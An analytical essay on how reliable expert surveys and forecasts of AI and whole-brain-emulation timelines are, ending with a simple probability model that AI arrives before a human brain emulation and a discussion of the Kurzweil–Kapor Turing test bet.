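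The human dates are hard to reconcile with another answer. Respondents were also asked whether a complete map of an animal's brain, together with recordings from its cells, would be enough in theory to build an emulation with that animal's memories. The median answer was 62 percent. Someone who gives that answer should not be 90 percent confident of a human emulation by 2200 unless they have another method in mind. The two medians may come from different people, so this doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent, but I suspect many respondents gave the dates little thought. Some left comments questioning what "emulation" meant.

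Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no notable effect of background or expertise, apart from one small correlation, but their detailed tests concern whether anyone could decode memories from a preserved brain, not when an emulation will arrive. Even on decoding, the median estimate was 30 percent among the engram experts and 50 percent among the conference group. With only 33 engram experts, this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), but it could also be real.

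In 2011, David Dalrymple was 99.8 percent confident that his worm project would produce a working simulation by 2020. Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were far more cautious, with a median estimate of a 10 percent chance of a worm emulation by 2035.

### Who answers

A survey's result can depend on who answers it. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 on which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many of 17 options as they liked. Of the 72 respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 46 percent chose whole brain emulation, while none of the 29 who were among the most-cited AI researchers did.

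The gap is too large to be due to chance. People who attended AGI conferences already believed in aiming directly at general intelligence, unlike most AI researchers at the time. Müller and Bostrom had also hosted the conferences, in Oxford, and Bostrom had co-written the 2008 emulation roadmap. The attendees knew who was running the survey, and 65 percent of them replied, compared with 29 percent of the most-cited researchers.

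Overall, 29 percent of respondents ticked emulation, but that figure depends on how many people from each group replied. If 29 conference attendees and 72 top researchers had replied, and opinions within each group had stayed the same, it would have been about 17 percent. Ticking emulation meant only that the respondent thought it might contribute, not that they expected it to come first.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that AGI researchers might also be predisposed to expect early dates. Their dates were only slightly earlier, with a median of 2040 for an even chance of such machines, compared with 2050 for the most-cited researchers. Selection distorted opinions about the route far more than opinions about the date.

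The later surveys by Grace and colleagues guard against this problem better. In 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50. The team also looked up public information on samples of people who did and did not respond. People working in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which is a pity because they are the most likely to have seen unreleased models.

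AI researchers may also misjudge their own work. Grace and colleagues asked some of them to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, and the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical". Perhaps people notice a job's difficulties more when they do it themselves.

### Every task or every occupation

The October 2023 survey is still the newest of these with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 but has said only that the results are coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

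Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI by having one group estimate when unaided machines could do every **task** better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimate when machines could do so for every **occupation**. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of each outcome.

| Survey | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
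|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap of decades in the first survey too, with full automation of labour forecast for 122 years after that survey.

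*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", which some respondents may have ignored. Grace and colleagues mention other differences that could have affected the answers. Only the group asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be especially hard to automate. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery probably makes full automation seem further off than the phrase "every task" does.

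A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success. The others gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For every task, the first version led to a 50 percent chance in 17 years and the second in 34.

The year 2047 is therefore not very reliable. The movement between surveys is more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. From 2022 to 2023, a period in which ChatGPT came out, the even-odds date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for every occupation had moved 26 years later, while the date for every task had hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022)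 reports on people who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant.

Dates on prediction platforms, where people post forecasts and update them as news arrives, have also moved earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Good forecasters should not be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move. If they expect to say 2031 in two years, they have a reason to say it now. A few moves in one direction can be chance, but a long run of them would mean that forecasters keep reacting too little to the evidence.

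### Checking the milestones

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, some of which AI has since done. For the hardest tasks, Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports that respondents gave AI an even chance by 2045 (22 years) of proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and by 2050 (27 years) of solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

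AI has plainly met the theorem milestone. In October 2026 OpenAI released full solutions to about 234 open mathematical problems from a single model. AI has almost as clearly met the harder milestone, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof may not strictly count, because the question required AI to solve the problem without further human input and a person worked with Anthropic's models on it. But that would be an odd reason to keep expecting the milestone in 2050.

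An early arrival doesn't show that a 50 percent date was unreasonable, because half of such events should come early. These came very early. If the chance of success is the same each year and reaches 50 percent after 27 years, the chance within the first three years is

1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7 percent

For the 22-year milestone it is 9 percent. The two outcomes are closely related, so together they count as little more than one surprise.

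It is harder to tell whether AI has reached the easier milestones. Respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular purpose. By the end of 2025, AI systems had passed the human baseline on average in a set of machine learning problems that included fine-tuning a model, so AI has probably reached this milestone early too. A fair check of the forecasts would cover all 39 tasks, including physical ones. Respondents expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence about when that will happen.

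Researchers have not always been too pessimistic. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey. The later respondents gave a later date for 15 of them, so by their estimates the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic.

### Experts against trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI results that surprised most participants. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

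| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The average log loss on these four outcomes was 1.55 for the experts and 2.60 for the superforecasters.

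The climate questions are evidence against the idea that experts know something about AI that general forecasters miss. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than the actual $7.50 a kilogram, but the experts were further off, with a median forecast of $3.50 to the superforecasters' $4.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured, and the superforecasters 32 times as much. Experts in both fields were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

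Individual forecasters in this tournament did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such formulas tend to predict well. Still, people's knowledge of bottlenecks and relevance did not visibly make their forecasts more accurate than simply extending the trend.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with what happened. Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, though usually not much, and half expected AI to match humans at every task by 2030.

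| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
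| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The forecasters predicted test scores well but were poor at predicting what would happen outside the tests. They also gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

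The institute now runs a monthly panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

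The experts' forecast implies one doubling every seven months. METR had already measured a doubling time of 4.7 months for the models of 2024, and extending that trend would have given about five hours. The median expert also didn't expect an even chance of reaching eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts seem to have expected progress to slow drastically after 2026. I think it's more likely that they didn't work out the doubling times than that they knew of an obstacle the chart doesn't show.

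Programming is a similar case. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one batch of problems. The batches change, so this result doesn't formally settle either forecast question.

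Most of these errors are in the same direction, but they don't show whose long-range dates to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the early questions barely correlated with their views about risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter.

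Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The median expert puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in about 2057.

Ambiguous wording also led the institute, after criticism, to correct a result in *Introducing LEAP*, its report on the panel's launch. The question had asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, so the same answer could represent very different forecasts. A panelist who expected 30 percent of colleagues to choose "rapid progress" could have meant that there was a 30 percent chance of everyone choosing it, or that a minority was certain to. A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that the panel's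 baseline scenario was so ambitious that it may have pulled answers towards faster progress.

### Forecasts about brains

None of the 38 graded tournament questions concerned brain science, and the neuroscientists' dates are too far in the future to grade. Most of the brain forecasts whose dates have passed came from individuals. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording's forecast about neural recording was roughly right. Dalrymple was too optimistic about how soon researchers would simulate a worm, Henry Markram about emulating a human brain, and Christof Koch about finding the neural basis of consciousness.

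Stevenson and Kording extended a trend in the work of many laboratories, while Dalrymple and Markram forecast the progress of projects they led. This fits the planning fallacy, in which people who lead a project know its plan in detail but find it harder to picture the delays. But these are only four cases, and people remember dramatic misses more easily than ordinary successes.

An older poll with a larger sample was taken in 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Müller and Bostrom report that 12 of the 110 people who answered said within ten years. Those 12 were wrong on any ordinary reading, since nobody had such a simulation by 2016. Another 15 said between 11 and 25 years, a range that ends in 2031. The largest group, 44 people, said more than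 50 years.

### Combining judgements

The method used to combine a group's answers into one number affects the result. Across all respondents, Müller and Bostrom's median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The mean was later because a few people chose dates centuries away, and nobody could choose a date in the past to offset them. The 2025 survey used the median of the forecasters' own medians, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

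A common alternative for probabilities is to average the log odds. This method converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), averages the results and converts that average back into a probability. Suppose three people give an event 1, 10 and 50 percent. The mean is 20 percent, the median is 10 percent and the log-odds average is 9.4 percent. Log odds rightly treat the difference between 1 and 10 percent as large, since one person thinks the event is ten times as likely as the other does. However, a single careless answer of 0.0001 percent can drag the average down.

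Sometimes the best combined forecast lies outside the range of the individual forecasts. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds separate evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true. Each says 75 percent. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, get 9 to 1 and say 90 percent. But if both people had read the same paper, the combined forecast should stay at 75 percent. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so combining them well requires knowing where people got their information.

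Shared information also limits what a large group can achieve. If each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent, averaging 100 estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth of one person's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 71 percent, and adding a million more people would barely reduce it further.

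The 2022 tournament shows both effects. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a large gain, but there was no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend. Averaging could not have corrected the forecasts for the Olympiad gold medal, because nearly everyone's were too low. The two groups' figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent, so no average of them could have exceeded 8.6.

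A median can also hide a split in opinion. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely a preserved brain was to retain enough information to decode some memories, the median answer was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Respondents also tended to assume that others agreed with them, with a correlation of 0.76 between their own answers and their guesses about everyone else's.

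Surveying another thousand neuroscientists would make their median predicted date for a mouse brain emulation more stable, but not more accurate if they all underestimate how much AI will speed up brain mapping.

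## One claim tested: will AI arrive before a human brain emulation?

The surveys asked AI researchers about AI and neuroscientists about brains. To judge whether AI will arrive before a human brain emulation, we need estimated dates for both and some idea of how progress in one field affects the other. Published forecasts are enough to give the claim a rough probability.

### Defining the two events

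A fair test sets a strict standard for AI and a loose one for human brain emulation. If AI still arrives first, loosening its standard or tightening the one for emulation would only increase its lead.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, offer a demanding standard for AI. They forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Resolution criteria for the two events might read as follows:

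- **AI.** An independent panel chooses 200 month-long computer-based projects from 50 occupations in advance. Judges who don't know who did the work rate at least 95 percent of the AI system's results as highly as a leading specialist's. The system must not be a copy of a brain.
- **Emulation.** A computer model built from scans of human brains includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in a human brain and controls a virtual body. For ten minutes, judges cannot tell its conversation and movements from those of real people. It does not have to copy a particular person or form lasting memories, but its builders may not attach a language model to do the talking.

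Without the rule against brain copies, a team of emulated specialists could satisfy both definitions on the same day. The lenient standard for emulation also fits what forecasters expect. Schons thinks the first emulations will be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, most estimates concern models without long-term changes in their synapses. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn.

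No single trend is enough to predict the date of either event. Nobody knows what value METR's time horizon must reach for AI to have arrived, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) have started to extrapolate revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers as well. Emulation needs several abilities at once, so its date depends on whichever is developed last.

### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

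Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, built a model around that last point. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew the uncertain inputs at random 100,000 times and recorded when emulation arrived in each imagined future. The date in each one is

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He generated the three dates like this:

- **Hardware.** The model picks a level of biological detail, usually close to a detailed electrical model of each neuron, and works out the computing required. It then picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. An S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resample of historical data on computing, gives the year when that budget buys enough.
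- **Scanning.** Serious work on scanning whole brains begins at some point within 30 years. Success takes about ten years more, with a standard deviation of ten.
- **Neuroscience.** Learning to turn scans into a running model begins at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years.

In 20 percent of the futures, computing levelled off before it was good enough for emulation, so emulation never came. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. Hardware was the last piece to arrive in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

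These results depend heavily on the curve for computing.

| Curve for computing | Median date, if emulation arrives | Emulation never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, main data | 2064 | 20% |
| S-shaped, older data | 2059 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 0%, since the curve eventually reaches any level |

In *Computing cost floor soon* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson mainly objected that an S-shaped curve forces the cost of computing to hit a floor soon and stay there. Replacing the curve with a single exponential removes the floor and makes emulation certain in the model, but it also delays the median date by 51 years. This is because a single exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

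The S-shaped curves are also hard to believe at the extremes. Their 90 percent interval for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, one dollar buys about three trillion times the operations per second that Sandberg says a kilogram of matter could perform using one atom per bit.

Hardware may no longer be the main obstacle. The memo estimates that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if it updated each synapse only when a signal reached it, and 400,000 to 1 million if it updated every synapse at every time step. At the memo's central figure of $40,000 an hour for the first method, a billion dollars would run one emulation for nearly three years. If that level of detail is enough, a project at the top of Sandberg's budget range could afford the computing now. Schons also thinks the harder problem is getting the data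 to set each neuron's parameters.

This should make emulation earlier than Sandberg's model implies, but it leaves the date depending mostly on how long it takes to interpret the scans, the input he knew least about. He wrote that nobody can say how long that will take until they learn what kind of problem it is. He also called the model largely a combination of his own guesses, to be taken "with a great deal of salt".

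### Schons's dates

Writing in 2026, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, given an investment of around $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

He calls these budgets and dates optimistic, so the late 2040s should not be read as his median. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. That puts the human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s, or about 22 to 72 years from now. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 40 years from now, or 2066.

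That is very close to Sandberg's 2064, but the agreement is weak evidence because both men relied on judgement as well as trends, and Schons thanks Sandberg in his acknowledgements. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a much later median date of 2125 for a human emulation.

### Current dates for AI

Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

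These dates are new. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an easier goal, automated programming, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds in November mainly because of an estimate by METR. It suggested that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4 percent.

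A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but the estimate covers only one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's earlier errors were also in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, which they later raised to about 75 percent.

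Other forecasters expect general AI later. In 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was 2031, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives dates that imply about 2057. Their different definitions explain some of the 30-year gap, but probably not most of it.

### What AI would do for brain mapping

The date of the first human brain emulation depends partly on AI, which already traces neurons and could do much more. Schons expects extraordinary acceleration in some steps but doubts that the whole process will speed up as much. Researchers have to cut, stain and image real tissue, and faster software doesn't speed up the chemical reactions involved.

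The memo estimates how quickly emulation could follow if very capable AI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that AI would make tracing and proofreading almost free, that scanning would still destroy the brain, and that somebody would spend around $10 billion. Three steps would remain, mostly one after another.

| Step | Time | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons compute and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
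| Testing the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Each failed attempt means scanning again |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Each of 1.2 million tissue blocks needs 4 to 5 days of processing |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's discussion gives about six months as a very optimistic estimate and more than a year as a more realistic one, while its summary gives "several years".

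The shorter figures look too short for a faithful copy of a person. The memo leaves open how many experiments it would take to learn how synapses change. It estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The scan also needs equipment that hasn't been built. A one-year scan would take about 16,000 microscopes and a three-month scan about 64,000, but manufacturers now make a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. They would have to build the rest during the neuron experiments.

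Another reason testing is slow is that researchers need a year of data from living mice to find out whether an emulated mouse still learns like a mouse after a year. The lenient emulation event defined above avoids this problem because it requires only ten minutes of behaviour.

The memo could also be too pessimistic. It argues that even superintelligent AI probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, but its author admits not looking very hard for one.

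Whether emulation follows advanced AI by seven months or ten years, AI still arrives first. AI can help emulation arrive first only through weaker systems that speed up brain research before advanced AI exists, as tracing programs do now.

### A probability for the claim

A simple model can combine the two dates. Let T_A and T_B be the waiting times for AI and for emulation, and suppose that their logarithms are jointly normal, with means μA and μB, standard deviations σA and σB, and correlation ρ.

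AI comes first when ln T_B − ln T_A is greater than zero. This difference is also normal. Its mean is μB − μA and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB, so

P(AI first) = Φ((μB − μA) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

This illustration uses a median of 8 years for AI, which lies between the forecasts above, and 38 years for emulation, which matches Sandberg's 2064. With σA set to 1 and σB to 0.8, AI has about a two-thirds chance of arriving in 3 to 22 years, and emulation has the same chance of arriving in 17 to 85 years. Sandberg's quartiles, counted from today, imply a σB of only about 0.5, so 0.8 leaves room for his model to be wrong.

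The difference in means is ln(38/8) = 1.56. With no correlation, the denominator is √1.64 = 1.28, and the probability is Φ(1.22), or about 89 percent. With ρ = 0.5, the denominator falls to √0.84 = 0.92, and the probability rises to about 96 percent.

The correlation raises the probability that AI arrives first because AI was already more likely to do so. Emulation comes first mostly in futures where AI is unusually slow or emulation unusually fast, and a positive correlation makes it less likely that one is slow while the other is fast. But if the correlation exists because AI speeds up brain mapping, the median for emulation should also be earlier. Moving that median from 38 years to 25 while keeping ρ at 0.5 brings the probability that AI arrives first back to 89 percent.

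The next table changes the first illustration, with ρ = 0, in other ways.

| Change | Chance that AI comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| AI median of 1 year, near the forecast by Lifland and colleagues | More than 99% |
| AI median of 30 years, near the expert panel's | 57% |
| Emulation median of 22 years, Schons's optimistic date | 79% |
| Emulation median of 98 years, from the neuroscientists' survey | 97% |
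| σA of 2 instead of 1 | 77% |
| σB of 1.6 instead of 0.8 | 80% |
| ρ of −0.5 | 84% |
| AI median of 30 years and emulation median of 22 | 40% |

The AI median matters most because forecasters disagree about the AI date by a factor of 30, compared with a factor of four to five for the emulation date. The formula depends only on the ratio of the medians, so doubling the AI median has the same effect as halving the emulation median, and either change gives 75 percent.

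The memo says there is "essentially no overlap" between the dates for AI and the dates for emulation. That holds for people who expect AI within a decade, but the panel's median date for AI is later than Schons's optimistic date for emulation. Someone who accepted both dates should think emulation slightly more likely to come first.

The model also assumes that both events eventually happen. If there is a 20 percent chance that nobody ever emulates a human brain, as in Sandberg's main run, and AI is certain to arrive, the probability that AI arrives first is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.89, or 91 percent. The illustration also favors emulation by giving a 9 percent chance of a human emulation before 2040, nearly four times Sandberg's figure.

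### Evidence that would change the answer

If 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has slowed development, the forecasting method used by Lifland and colleagues will have failed, and the median date for AI should move later. A long delay alone would not make emulation more likely than AI to come first. Under the illustrative inputs, if neither has arrived by the end of 2034, the chance that AI comes first falls only from 89 to about 80 percent.

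A deliberate pause could matter more. Adding ten years to the AI median lowers the probability that AI arrives first to 72 percent, and it would fall further if some of the money and researchers moved from AI to emulation. Slow AI progress could then accompany fast brain science, making the correlation between them negative. According to the memo, a global moratorium on AI is unlikely, but it is the main situation in which emulations could arrive in time to be useful.

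For brain emulation, the evidence to watch for is an emulated fly or fish by about 2034 that passes tests its builders didn't train it for. If the same methods then worked on a mouse without major changes, Schons's optimistic date for humans would become a reasonable median estimate. Repeated failure to emulate a fly, despite good data and enough money, would support the neuroscientists' later dates.

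A human brain emulation may come with less warning than this sequence suggests. In Sandberg's model, if hardware is the last requirement to be met, working emulations of smaller animals appear well before the human one. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough can come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress. If a billion dollars already buys enough computing, a sudden breakthrough has become more likely.

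### The right date for the wrong reason

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil made a related bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 for charity at stake (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). In this test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which.

His argument relied partly on brain science. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected reverse-engineering the human brain to lead to programs that could think like a person. Developers of language models instead trained them on huge amounts of text, without first working out how the brain produces language.

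These models have since passed some versions of the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time, and the judges often found the machine more human (PsyPost, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

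Kurzweil may therefore be right about the date even though an important part of his reasoning was wrong. If he wins, that will be some evidence that he judges dates well, but hardly any that AI needed to learn from the brain. Similarly, AI will probably arrive before a human brain emulation, but a shorter doubling time is not enough to show this. A better reason to expect it is that most forecasters think AI has less far to go.

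Nobody has won the bet yet, because its terms are much stricter than an ordinary chat with a machine. In the rules set out by Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

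A machine that was indistinguishable from a person could easily fail. If the judges ranked the candidates at random, it would pass the second test only somewhat more than half the time. The rules call for at least three such trials in a session but don't say how many the computer must pass. They also exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a computer, even an external one. Taken literally, this rule would exclude almost every possible judge. A three-person committee, with one member for each side and one in between, has to settle such details.

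*How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that Kurzweil himself rejected a 2014 claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test, and predicted a long period of dubious claims. The bet stays open until the end of 2029. Forecasters on the Metaculus question posted by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a pass under its terms at 85 percent. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance of winning at 60 percent. The two forecasts may date from different times, but the Manifold market also requires the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to announce that Kurzweil has won. A machine could be good enough by 2029 without Kurzweil officially winning if the committee couldn't agree on the result.
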